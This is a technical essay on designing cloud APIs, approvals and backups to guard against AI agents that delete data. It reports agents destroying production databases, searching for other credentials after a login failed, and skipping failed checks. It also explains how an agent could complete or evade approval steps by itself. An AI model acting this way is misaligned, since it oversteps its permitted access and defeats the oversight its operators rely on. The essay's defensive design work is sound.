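If customers keep paying full price for resources pending deletion, an agent told to reduce costs has a reason to look for the purge command. Including a short recovery window in the normal price removes that reason. The provider will need a cap to stop customers from using deleted volumes as free storage. When a customer reaches the cap, the server should refuse further deletions or start charging for them, but it should never purge an older volume before its window ends.

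Under AIP-164, a deleted resource's identifier stays reserved, which Google acknowledges is awkward for tools like Terraform. If a server frees the identifier instead and another resource takes it before the restore, the server should restore the old resource under a new identifier. It must not overwrite the replacement, which may already hold new orders or bookings.

Deleting a project or an environment should mark everything inside it as pending deletion, with one purge time and one shared deletion number. The server uses this number to restore only the resources removed by that deletion. Without it, restoring a project might also bring back a database that the owner had deliberately deleted a week earlier.

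Snapshots and backups should last at least as long as the resource they came from. Railway's final step runs `zfs destroy -r`, which recursively deletes a ZFS volume and its snapshots. This is safe after the recovery window, but at the time of the request it would also delete the snapshots the customer needs to restore the volume.

An API can skip the recovery window for copies if the original has one. In AWS Secrets Manager, a customer has to remove a secret's copies in other Regions before deleting the original. AWS deletes each copy immediately, but the customer can restore the original during its recovery window and copy it again.

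### Who hears about it, and who can act

The account that requested the deletion may belong to an agent, so the API should notify people who can restore the resource, through at least two channels, such as email and a dashboard banner. The notice should identify the resource, the environment and the token used, and include the purge time and instructions for cancelling. A second message shortly before the purge takes almost no effort to send and gives someone returning from holiday another chance to cancel.

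The provider also has to store the contact details somewhere that the deletion doesn't touch. After its 2022 outage, Atlassian promised better backups of its key contacts, and support tools that would let customers get help without a valid site address or Atlassian ID, both of which a customer may lose when their site disappears.

Restoring a resource should require fewer permissions than deleting it. Anyone who can delete a resource, including an agent, should be able to restore it, as long as the restore can't overwrite anything newer. An agent that recognises its mistake could then reverse it within seconds, and a company wouldn't have to wait for a particular administrator in another time zone. The exception is data that the company was legally required to erase, which the provider can block from being restored.

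Very few accounts should be able to purge data. The scheduled purge job needs this right, and perhaps one administrator role should have it with a second person's approval. After its outage, Atlassian committed in its original review to block any deletion of customer data that hadn't first gone through a soft delete. In a later update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services able to carry out deletions, and announced a new control called Site Delayed Deletion.

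A delayed delete also needs a limit on how much one caller can delete in a given period. Atlassian's script removed about 38 sites a minute, too fast for anyone to read the deletion notices. With a limit of 20 sites an hour, the script would have stopped after 20, and an engineer would have had to find out why. The limit has to count every resource removed, including those inside a deleted project, because an agent can delete hundreds of resources with one request.

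For most APIs, Google advises against letting one request delete everything that matches a filter, because deletions are generally irreversible and a filter makes it easy to lose a lot of data by accident. If a service needs this feature, the first request could return only the number of matches and some examples, and a second could mark exactly the resources that matched as pending deletion.

### Flags that skip the window

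Secrets Manager keeps a deleted secret for 30 days by default. The caller can shorten this to as little as seven days but can't extend it. The caller can also set `ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery` in the delete request, after which nobody can recover the secret.

AWS added forced deletion later to help automated jobs that delete and recreate secrets (AWS, 2018). Those jobs had trouble because a secret keeps its name while its deletion is pending. Customers still can't reuse the name in the console until the recovery window ends, and AWS support advises anyone who needs an immediate deletion to force it. Releasing the name right away would probably have solved most of the problem and kept the undo.

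An agent asked to recreate a secret could hit the same naming error, look it up and find forced deletion described as the fix. AWS's reference page lists one permission, `secretsmanager:DeleteSecret`, for both recoverable and forced deletion. An administrator who wants to allow only recoverable deletion therefore has to restrict the force-delete flag, and should test that the restriction works.

The flag also stops AWS from returning its usual "not found" error when the secret doesn't exist. This is useful for a script that repeats a request after losing its connection, but an agent that mistyped the name would get no hint of the mistake.

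The script that Atlassian ran in the wrong mode had the same weakness. Its permanent mode existed for compliance, according to the company's statement in TechRadar, but the same script also handled everyday deletions. A separate program with its own credentials would have made the mistake much harder to make.

Separating delete from purge also works in an API. If purge is a flag on the ordinary delete request, any token that can delete can usually purge as well, and the two requests differ by a single word.

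### Where a delay still fails

Railway's users have found that data can survive a deletion and still be hard to get back. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, from July 2026, a customer had deleted the volume of a development database still in use and tried to rescue it by attaching it to another service. Railway's command-line tool reported success and listed the volume as attached and "Ready", with its scheduled deletion date. But the customer couldn't open any files, the dashboard didn't show the volume, and detaching it had no visible effect. The customer eventually gave up on the data, although the restoration link should have brought it back.

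Another customer had the opposite problem and needed to cancel a deletion. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 said that someone had accidentally deleted a production database service. The customer had recreated the service and reattached the volume, and the website was working again, but the volume was still due for permanent deletion on 12 August. Railway's automated support referred the customer to the link in the administrator's email. The thread later closed for lack of activity, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the link in time.

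The second report seems to conflict with the explanation in the first thread that a pending volume is effectively frozen. Both customers tried to attach the volume, which is what most people would try first. An API can make that safe by treating an attach request as a restore, or by refusing it with an error that includes instructions for restoring the volume. It should never report success and leave the purge date in place.

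A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect against deletions inside a database. When an agent empties a table, the volume stays active, so no recovery window begins. Of the four incidents in which agents destroyed data, a delay on deleting volumes and database servers would have helped PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, but not SaaStr or the Supabase developer, whose agents sent commands to databases that were never deleted themselves.

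For those cases, the database needs its own undo. Many databases can log every change and use the log to rebuild the data as it was at a chosen time. An application can also apply the same state machine to individual rows, marking them as deleted and hiding them. An agent that connects directly to the database can bypass this by dropping or emptying tables, unless its permission to do so is removed.

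### Saving the state first when the provider has no undo

If the provider deletes immediately, as Akamai does with Linode volumes, the customer can put a delayed delete in front of the provider's API. The agent sends its request to a small service that holds the token for the provider's API. The service detaches the volume, labels it with a purge date and replies that the deletion is pending. A scheduled job sends the real delete request when that date arrives. Before then, the customer can restore the volume by reattaching it, with its data unchanged.

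For resources that can't be detached and kept in this way, the service takes a snapshot and waits until the provider reports it as complete. Before deleting the original, it checks that the snapshot can be restored and will survive the deletion. In either design, the agent must have no other working token, since the PocketOS agent would have used the token it found to bypass the service.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) makes saving the state one of four principles for software that runs agents. In its implementation, a component called Chronicle copies a file or configuration before the agent overwrites or deletes it, and links each copy to the action that triggered it. The agent can't alter the copies, and the user can restore one with a rollback command. By default, Chronicle keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days.

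The limit on the number of copies could cause files to be lost in a large accident. If Chronicle discards the oldest copies first, an agent that deletes 150 files one at a time would cause the first 50 copies to be discarded before the user noticed anything. A limit based only on time would avoid this but use more storage.

Parallax can't by itself reverse a deletion in the cloud. Fokou designed the implementation for a personal agent on the user's own machine and acknowledges that Chronicle may not be able to reverse calls to outside services. A `volumeDelete` request is such a call. He recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. A developer could also extend the design by having the executor take a cloud snapshot before the deletion. Fokou's tests measured how many of 280 simulated attacks the software blocked, which was 98.9% in the default configuration. He doesn't report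 any restores, so the tests don't show how well the recovery works.

There is better evidence on undo from agents that repair cloud systems. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that detect a failure, diagnose it and try to fix it without human help. The system treats each repair plan as a transaction of up to 20 commands. It records the state beforehand, runs the commands and compares the severity of the problem before and after:

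μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here *A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the broken service guarantees and *L* the lost capacity, such as unhealthy machines. The weights *w* set how much each counts. STRATUS keeps the repair if μ has not risen and the system hasn't crashed, and otherwise undoes everything.

STRATUS saves each change on a stack, along with the earlier state of the affected resource, and undoes changes starting with the latest. It rejects destructive commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, the system may move it to a backup volume instead.

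In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. The agents can then try something else without the damage from the failed attempt.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the undo contributes on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, using the model GPT-4o. The full system solved nine problems (69.2%). When it could retry but not undo, it solved three (23.1%), and with a single attempt it solved two (15.4%). The failed repairs had apparently left the system harder to fix. The sample is small and the model is now old, but the gap is large, and it gives operators a reason to want an undo even if they aren't worried about safety. The full system was slower, taking about 14 minutes per problem, while the single attempt took just over one.

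The results on a second set of 18 problems are less convincing. STRATUS solved half of them, but in eight cases it benefited from a quirk of the test, in which restarting the failed parts made the fault disappear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not work on real faults that persist. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, found that the evidence for practices like these comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one study of agent applications in production.

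STRATUS's guarantee also holds only if the undo restores the earlier state exactly. This is realistic for settings in Kubernetes, the platform it manages, because Kubernetes works from a written description of what should be running. But restoring the description of a deleted database doesn't bring back its rows. And an undone repair leaves no trace for the other agents, but it may have made the outage worse for customers while it was under way.

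The severity measure has a similar gap. Deleting an old archive or the only backup might not trigger an alert, break a guarantee or reduce capacity, so μ would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change. The only protection then is its filter for destructive commands, which Chen and colleagues concede may not catch all of them. A customer who adapts the design for agents with access to data should therefore also check the data itself, for example by confirming that every table and backup that existed before the change still exists afterwards.

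## Deciding which calls need approval, and from whom

Many harmful calls have no undo that a customer can rely on, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether they should run. People who see hundreds of approval requests tend to stop reading them, so it helps to sort the calls and have people review only the ones that would be hard to reverse, rather than every change an agent makes.

### Five classes of action

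*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five Reversibility Classes for deciding which calls need approval and from whom. A class describes what could be restored if a call succeeded exactly as requested. It also depends on the caller's permissions, because an agent working alone at night can't use an undo that only an administrator can perform.

The table applies the definitions to four cloud calls. One appears twice because its class changed when the provider added an undo.

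| Class | Test | Suggested policy | Cloud call |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Run it | Listing the volumes in an account |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the earlier state by itself, and no outsider has seen the change | Run it, then notify somebody | Deleting a private, unused file from a bucket with soft delete, if the agent may restore files |
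| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance | Creating a server, which the agent can delete again but the customer has paid for |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Railway's `volumeDelete` since May 2026 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Never run it without explicit authorisation | Railway's `volumeDelete` before May 2026 |

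The old `volumeDelete` belongs in R4 even though PocketOS eventually got its data back, because Railway had not promised a restore. The current version belongs in R3 because the restoration link goes to an administrator. R3 also covers any change to access, credentials or availability. Deleting a production volume would stay in R3 even if the agent could restore it, because customers would have had an outage in the meantime.

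R1 is the hardest class to qualify for. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the agent must already have permission to restore it, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. An audit log often meets only the first condition. For example, it may contain the old value of a setting that the agent has no permission to change back.

One tool can fall into several classes depending on its inputs. Waghmare and Sufi give each tool the class of its worst effect and lower it only for narrowly defined inputs. A database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it doesn't automatically get a lower class because it can call a function that changes something. Any call that the software doesn't recognise is R4. Changes to cloud tags need the same care, because changing an accounting label is R1, but changing the tag that keeps a volume under a Recycle Bin rule could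 make a later deletion permanent.

A company can also move a call down to R1 by saving the earlier state first, as with the snapshots taken before a deletion. The call keeps its original class unless the software receives confirmation of the copy before the call runs. A copy can't undo a disclosure, so sending a customer list to an outsider remains R4.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers with help from AI, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. Their software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show only that the code follows those rules.

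MCP already has a simpler way to mark risky tools. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They cover whether the tool only reads (default no), whether it may destroy something (default yes), whether repeating a call has no further effect (default no), and whether the tool deals with the outside world (default yes). A tool without hints therefore counts as potentially destructive. Programs that connect to a server must treat its hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, because the hints aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

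To compare the two systems, Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches the outside world became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the class derived from the hints differed from their own label. With the same approval threshold, using the hints instead of the labels would remove the approval requirement from 20 tools and add it to 41 others. Ten tools labelled irreversible had a read-only hint.

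These differences don't prove the hints wrong, because the labels are unreliable too. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, the class of changes that an agent may make without asking, and he kept only one of them in that class. His review isn't independent evidence either, because he approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. One proposal treated a browser search tool as read-only, although it could write its output to a file.

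Waghmare and Sufi then applied their approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing tasks such as banking, office work and customer service. Some runs contained planted instructions from an attacker. They could link the attack's success to a particular action in 29 of the runs where it worked.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
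|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask for every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard explains the difference between the last two rows. Once an agent has read any data, the guard classifies any call that could send data outside as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. In this test, the list was empty and visits to web pages counted as possible leaks. When the researchers treated those visits as ordinary reading, the score fell back to 18.

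The last column is more informative for someone worried about deletions. Sorting calls by class produced slightly more approval requests than asking for every write, because the software asks for approval of everything from R2 upwards and few of these writes qualified as R1. Sorting reduces interruptions only if many calls are restorable or the company accepts some risk in the middle classes. The replay can't show what people would have approved, or whether the agent would have found another way after a refusal.

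### When a restore destroys newer work

Other people often do legitimate work after an agent makes a mistake, and a restore can erase that work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, another edit followed, and they then restored the copy from before the agent's change. In all eight of these tests, the restore removed both edits.

A three-way merge compares the original copy, the agent's version and the current file. It kept the later edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When both changes were on the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person.

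In a similar case, the agent created a database table, somebody added a row, and the undo dropped the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compares only the starting and final states would have passed.

For changes to existing rows, the researchers used a conditional undo. Suppose an agent sets the price of booking 7 from 40 to 0. The undo could be:

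`UPDATE bookings SET price = 40 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 0`

If somebody has since corrected the price to 45, the condition fails and the undo leaves the correction in place. In the tests, this kind of undo restored the old value unless somebody had changed the row again, in which case it did nothing.

A restore over a live database is therefore destructive and needs the same approval as any other destructive call. It is safer to restore into a separate database and copy the missing records across, as PocketOS would have had to do with the bookings it re-entered by hand. The experiments were small and ran the edits one at a time, so they don't cover changes that arrive during a restore.

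### Searching for an inverse action

Software can look for a way to reverse the particular call an agent proposes, instead of giving each tool a fixed label. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hand-written list of how each tool's effects can be reversed and a record of the system's current state. For every proposed change, the software searches the list for one or more steps that would undo it.

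Each step gets a score φ between 0 and 1. Here *w* is the list author's confidence in an entry, and *l* is the share of value lost when a step only compensates for the change.

| What the list contains | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | *w* |
| An inverse that works only under a condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A compensating step | *w*(1 − *l*) |
| Something used up for good, or an effect on the outside world | 0 |

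The score of a whole recovery plan π is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), for all steps *u* in π

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete plan or the score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to delete a volume that has a fresh snapshot. If the list gives "create a volume from the snapshot" a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the deletion may go ahead. If the agent also wants to delete the snapshot, that step scores 0, which reduces the whole plan's score to 0. The reversibility ratio of Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, can stay high despite a purge if there are many harmless steps.

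Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The score for completed tasks rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On a scale from 0 to 1, four models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on airline tasks. Scores on shop tasks often fell, and gpt-oss-120B's dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR frequently blocked returns and exchanges because they affect the outside world, although customers may legitimately ask for them.

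Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. When Kang and colleagues kept only the exact inverses, the airline list was empty, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full list in the same set of tests, so refusing nearly every change seems to have worked about as well. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, and the researchers had no independent labels showing which blocked calls would have been harmful.

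POLAR and the Reversibility Classes both rely on correct written descriptions of what each tool does. POLAR doesn't carry out the recovery plan before approving a call, so a plan that looks complete may still fail. In a cloud account, the most useful descriptions would come from restore tests run with the agent's own credential.

### Can the agent complete the approval alone?

An approval step adds a second judgement only if the agent can't complete the step itself. Command-line prompts that accept "yes" or a flag don't add one, because the agent can supply either. Whether other forms of approval add one depends on who holds which permission.

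| Form of approval | Can the agent complete it alone? | How to require somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the resource's name | Yes | Combine it with another form |
| Deletion protection | Yes, if it can turn the setting off | Give that permission to another person |
| Review of a Terraform plan | Yes, if it can apply the plan | Keep the credential for applying plans in a separate system |
| Dry run | Yes | Send the result to a person who controls the real call |
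| Code sent through a separate channel | Only if it can read that channel | Keep the agent out of the mailbox or phone |
| Approval by several people | No, unless it controls enough of their accounts | Protect the list of approvers |

Google's console makes users enter a project's ID before shutting the project down. An agent already needs that ID for its API request, so requiring it doesn't show that a person approved the shutdown. Requiring a name can still help an agent catch a wrong target. If an API required a volume's name as well as its identifier before deleting it, the agent would have to look the volume up and might notice the word "production" in the result.

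Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, has turned on deletion protection by default for new customer environments since July 2025. According to its *Deletion protection in Grafana Cloud* (2025), the service then also rejects deletions from Terraform. But customers can turn the protection off in the web interface, through the API or in the Terraform file. An agent that can edit and apply that file could therefore turn the protection off and then delete the environment.

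A lien on a Google Cloud project has the same weakness, because a project's owner can remove the lien and then delete the project. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* describes how a company can require another person's approval. The company takes the permission to remove liens away from everybody and puts it in a separate role. Anyone who needs the role requests it with a reason, and an approver grants it for a limited time, such as an hour.

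The recommended setup applies to a whole folder of projects, so an approval meant for one old test project could let an agent remove the liens on every project in the folder for the next hour, unless the requester narrows the request. The approver should check the request's scope as well as its reason.

Plan review is better suited to agents that use Terraform. Terraform can save a plan to a file, and applying that file carries out exactly the listed changes. The agent prepares the plan with a read-only credential, a person reviews it, and a separate system applies it with a credential the agent never has. If the infrastructure's recorded state has changed since the plan was created, Terraform rejects the file as stale.

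The reviewer should start with the resources that the plan will destroy. In Grigorev's case, a plan for removing a few duplicates would have included the production database, its network and its load balancers. But a plan that lists a database doesn't show its contents, in this case two and a half years of homework, or which automated backups AWS will delete with it.

A dry run reports what a request would do without carrying it out, though the level of detail varies. The `DryRun` option in AWS's request for deleting a volume only checks whether the caller has permission. The real deletion could still fail, for example because the volume is attached to a server, and a successful check doesn't show whether the deletion is wise. A useful preview would name the resource, its environment and the backups that would be deleted with it. The server should then accept approval only for that exact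 list. People should also check that a preview is actually harmless, since the command that emptied the Supabase developer's database was meant for comparison.

A code sent by email or phone works if the agent has no access to either. AWS added such codes to its team approvals in February 2026 to stop administrators from resetting an approver's password and voting in that person's name. The approver receives six digits by email and has ten minutes and three attempts to enter them, according to AWS (2026). But an agent that manages the approver's inbox could read the code too.

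### Approval by several people

AWS's multi-party approval requires agreement from a set number of people in a team, such as two out of five. When someone requests a protected operation, AWS holds it and emails the team. The request expires after 24 hours, and AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains that a missing response counts as a rejection. Changes to the team also need the team's approval, so an administrator can't replace the approvers alone.

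Once enough people agree, AWS carries out the requested operation automatically. This suits an agent well, because the approval covers one call and the agent can't substitute another. The delay creates a small risk, since an operation that was safe when requested may not be safe when the last approver agrees. A system for deletions should therefore check again whether the resource is in use.

Customers can't use AWS's Multi-party approval service for ordinary deletions. In May 2026, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* listed certain operations on backup vaults, the import of root certificates for payment keys, and changes to the approval arrangements themselves. It did not list deleting a volume or an RDS database. A company that wants several people to approve those deletions has to build the step itself, by giving the permission to delete only to a small service that waits for the approvals.

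Azure's version also protects backups, using a separate resource called a Resource Guard. The caller needs permission on both the vault and the guard. The guard's owner has to approve before a vault administrator can shorten the soft delete period, or stop a backup and delete its data immediately. Without the guard, a single administrator can do either alone, according to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*.

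According to Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard*, someone other than the vault administrator must own the guard. Protection is strongest when the guard and the vault are in separate tenants, Azure's term for an organisation's own directory of users. Turning off soft delete always needs approval, but a company can exempt the deletion of backup data, so an auditor should check for exemptions. The guard doesn't cover the original disk or database.

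Azure's approver grants a temporary role and has to make sure that it ends. While the role lasts, the administrator can perform other protected operations. Google's Privileged Access Manager also grants temporary roles but removes them automatically. For an agent, approving a single call is safer than granting a role. If the provider offers only roles, a person can receive the role and make the call instead of the agent.

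An approver may be software. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes up to two rounds of approval with five approvals each, and allows software accounts and agents to give them. It suggests, for example, using a program that approves a request after checking it against a support ticket. If the agent making the request can also write tickets, it can create the evidence for its own approval. A company that wants a human to decide has to check whether the listed approvers are people.

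Adding approvers also helps less than expected if they don't read the request. Suppose each person wrongly approves a dangerous call 86% of the time, roughly the rate in a large test that Anthropic commissioned. If two people must both approve and they judge independently, the call gets through 74% of the time (0.86²). With five people, it still gets through 47% of the time. In practice, each person may assume that the others have checked, which would let more dangerous calls through. One person who knows whether the database is in use is probably a better choice than several managers who don't.

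### Why people stop reading prompts

Anthropic has published figures on approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. This suggests that people engage more when they review one substantial proposal instead of dozens of small ones. But most commands may be safe, and people may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the figures don't directly compare attention to danger.

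Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Once in each session, it replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which it did not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer protecting a production database would probably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to conclude that manual approval works poorly. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop over a session, since they were just as low at the start.

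Many users had already turned off some or all of the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that automatically allow certain commands. Some of those rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions that might do harm. Reading files and editing within the project need no review. For other actions, this model first makes a quick decision that is biased towards blocking, and reviews the action more carefully if that decision is to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step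 in.

In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. An earlier version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the missed cases, the model recognised the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned overwriting its history. Similarly, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's own agent deleted the database's disk when asked to analyse a connection error.

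Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This is sensible because a filter that misses one dangerous action in ten, though much better than a person approving requests inattentively, is too unreliable to be the last safeguard for the only copy of a database.

### Why a rule in the prompt does not bind the agent

Instead of requiring approval, a company could instruct the agent never to delete production data. This instruction is worth giving because, in tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code overstepped less when the prompt spelled out what it was authorised to do.

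But the model generates its next action from the instruction together with the task, error messages and everything else in the conversation, and no separate step checks the resulting request against the rule. If the model misidentifies the production database, it can apply the rule to the wrong database and delete the production one. Nothing enforced Lemkin's repeated warnings about a code freeze either.

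A permission check runs outside the model, so if a token lacks the right to delete volumes, the server rejects a delete request whatever the agent has concluded from the text it read.

Auto mode combines the two. The program sends risky actions to the reviewing model before they run, so the agent can't skip the review. The reviewing model can still misread the situation, because it too works from text. After a block, the agent is told to look for a safer method and not to work around the refusal. The agent can ignore this instruction, but the program counts the blocks and stops the agent once they reach the limit.

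Examples from Anthropic's incident log show why the limit matters. An agent whose login failed searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent found one in an unrelated file. Another agent failed a pre-release software check and tried again with an option that skipped it. An error message stops such an agent only if it has no other way to carry out the action.

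### A policy for 1,000 calls a day

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day while maintaining a company's cloud account. In the ordinary runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, 1,895 of 8,761 calls (about 22%) counted as writes, and this example uses the same share. Nobody has published a split between the classes for cloud maintenance, so this example assumes one: 780 calls in R0, 120 in R1, 60 in R2, 30 in R3 and 10 in R4.

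| Rule | Calls that reach a person | Average gap in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for every write | 220 | About 2 minutes |
| Ask for R2 and above | 100 | About 5 minutes |
| Ask for R3 and R4 | 40 | 12 minutes |
| Ask only if irreversible | 10 | 48 minutes |

Asking for every write would take most of somebody's day and probably produce careless approvals. As a rough guide, take the testers' catch rates of 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, and suppose a dangerous call is equally likely to be any of the 220. The reviewer would catch it about 8% of the time:

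(50 × 17% + 170 × 5%) / 220 ≈ 7.7%

With only ten prompts, the rate would stay at 17%, which is twice as good but still poor. Each request therefore also needs enough detail to make the reviewer think. It should include the resource's name and environment, the time of its newest backup, and who could restore it.

If the agent asks only about irreversible calls, 30 R3 calls a day run without review, including password changes and deletions that an administrator would have to reverse. For most companies, asking about both R3 and R4 calls is a better starting point. The 60 R2 calls can run within a daily spending limit, and the agent can report the 120 R1 calls afterwards.

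The owner of a resource should approve R3 calls on it. The agent should not have permission to make any of the ten R4 calls. It can prepare the request, and a separate service can carry it out after the owner and a second person have approved it. A recovery window reduces the number of R4 calls, because a deletion that an administrator can reverse moves from R4 to R3.

These numbers depend heavily on the labels. If one in a hundred of the other 210 writes is really irreversible, about two such calls a day will run under the wrong policy, some without an approval request. If most of the R1 calls belong in R2 or higher, as Sufi's review suggests they might, the rule for R2 and above would require approval almost as often as the rule for every write. The company should therefore start every unfamiliar call in R4 and move it down only after somebody has restored the result in a test.

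## Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

If an agent gets past an approval step, or a recovery window closes before anyone notices a deletion, the owner needs a copy that the agent could not delete. Many companies keep their backups where they would be deleted along with the original.

### How a backup disappears with its original

A backup on the same disk as the original is lost if the disk is lost. A small company might export its database every night to a folder on the database's own volume. Even if every export succeeds, deleting the volume deletes the backups along with the database.

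A cascading delete can remove a backup even if it is stored on other hardware. By default, for example, RDS deletes a database instance's automated backups along with the instance. If the backup survives, the agent may still hold a credential that lets it delete the backup with a second request.

It is unclear which of these explanations fits PocketOS. Qualls (2026), in *What happens when you delete everything?*, writes that Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, whereas Abdelwahab attributes their loss to a cascading deletion. Railway would have to move the backups if they shared a disk with the volume, but the delay it has since added would be enough to address a cascade.

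Qualls works in marketing for Upsun, a competitor. He writes that Upsun stores backups separately from customers' environments and takes a final one when a customer deletes a project. This keeps backups from being lost with a shared disk or in a cascading deletion, but he doesn't say whether a customer's token can delete them directly.

### Five levels of isolation

Each row of this table adds protection that the row above lacks, usually at a higher cost or with a slower restore.

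| Where the copy is | What it protects against | What can still destroy or block it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot beside the data | Bad edits and deleted rows | Deletion of the volume, if the snapshot goes with it | Storage |
| Separate storage in the same account | Loss of the disk, and cascading deletes | A credential that can delete in both places | Storage and a scheduled copy |
| Separate account that production can write to but not delete from | Deletion with any production credential | An administrator of the backup account | A second account to run and watch |
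| Storage locked for a fixed term | Early deletion by anyone, including administrators | Closure of the account, or loss of the encryption key | Storage that nobody can cancel |
| Another provider | Deletion or suspension of the whole account at the first provider | An agent that finds the second provider's credential | Transfer fees and a second system to learn |

These levels can be combined. For a production database, locked storage in a separate account is a sensible minimum, since it protects against both the agent and a careless administrator.

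An agent with permission to write backups can also do damage if the backup account, like Fokou's Chronicle, keeps only a limited number of copies. If the limit is ten, an agent that empties the database and then runs the backup job ten times to check that it works will replace every good copy with an empty one. In its *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number of them. The NCSC wrote this rule to protect against criminals, but it works equally well against an agent.

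Alternatively, the backup account can fetch the copies itself, with read access to production data. Production then needs no credential for the backup account, so an agent can't find one there. However, anyone who breaks into the backup account can also read production data.

The encryption key needs the same isolation as the backup copy, so the backup account should have its own key. The NCSC also suggests printing a master key and putting it in a safe, for services that allow this.

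### How a retention lock works

A retention lock gives each backup a date before which the provider won't delete it. Amazon S3's version is called Object Lock. When a file arrives in a bucket with a default retention period, AWS calculates the date:

retain until = time of upload + retention period

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for protecting a file from deletion until a set date, which authorised users can extend later. In compliance mode, nobody can shorten the date, including the account's root user, and the only way to delete the file early is to close the AWS account. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can shorten the date or delete the file early if the request includes a header that bypasses the lock.

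AWS's web console adds that header by default, so a privileged user can delete a file there, while the same user's API request fails unless it includes the header. In Railway's old arrangement, by contrast, the dashboard was the safer route. But an agent with the permission could add the header as easily as it adds `--yes` to a command, so only compliance mode protects against an agent with administrator rights.

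AWS can report that a delete succeeded when the locked backup is still intact. If the request names a particular version of a locked file, AWS returns "Access Denied". If it names only the file, AWS adds the usual delete marker and returns a success code. The agent would then report that it had deleted the backup, and an engineer glancing at the bucket would probably believe it.

A program that uploads a backup can set its own retention period, which overrides the bucket's default. If a misconfigured job sets a one-day period, its backups stay locked for only one day. The company can prevent this with a bucket policy that sets minimum and maximum retention periods.

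AWS Backup, which manages copies of disks and databases, locks a whole vault of backups at once. The customer can remove a compliance lock during an initial grace period of at least 72 hours. After that, according to AWS, neither the customer nor AWS can remove it while the vault contains backups. An API request creates a compliance lock only if it includes the parameter `ChangeableForDays`. An agent told to "lock the backups" could easily omit this parameter and create a governance lock, which is weaker.

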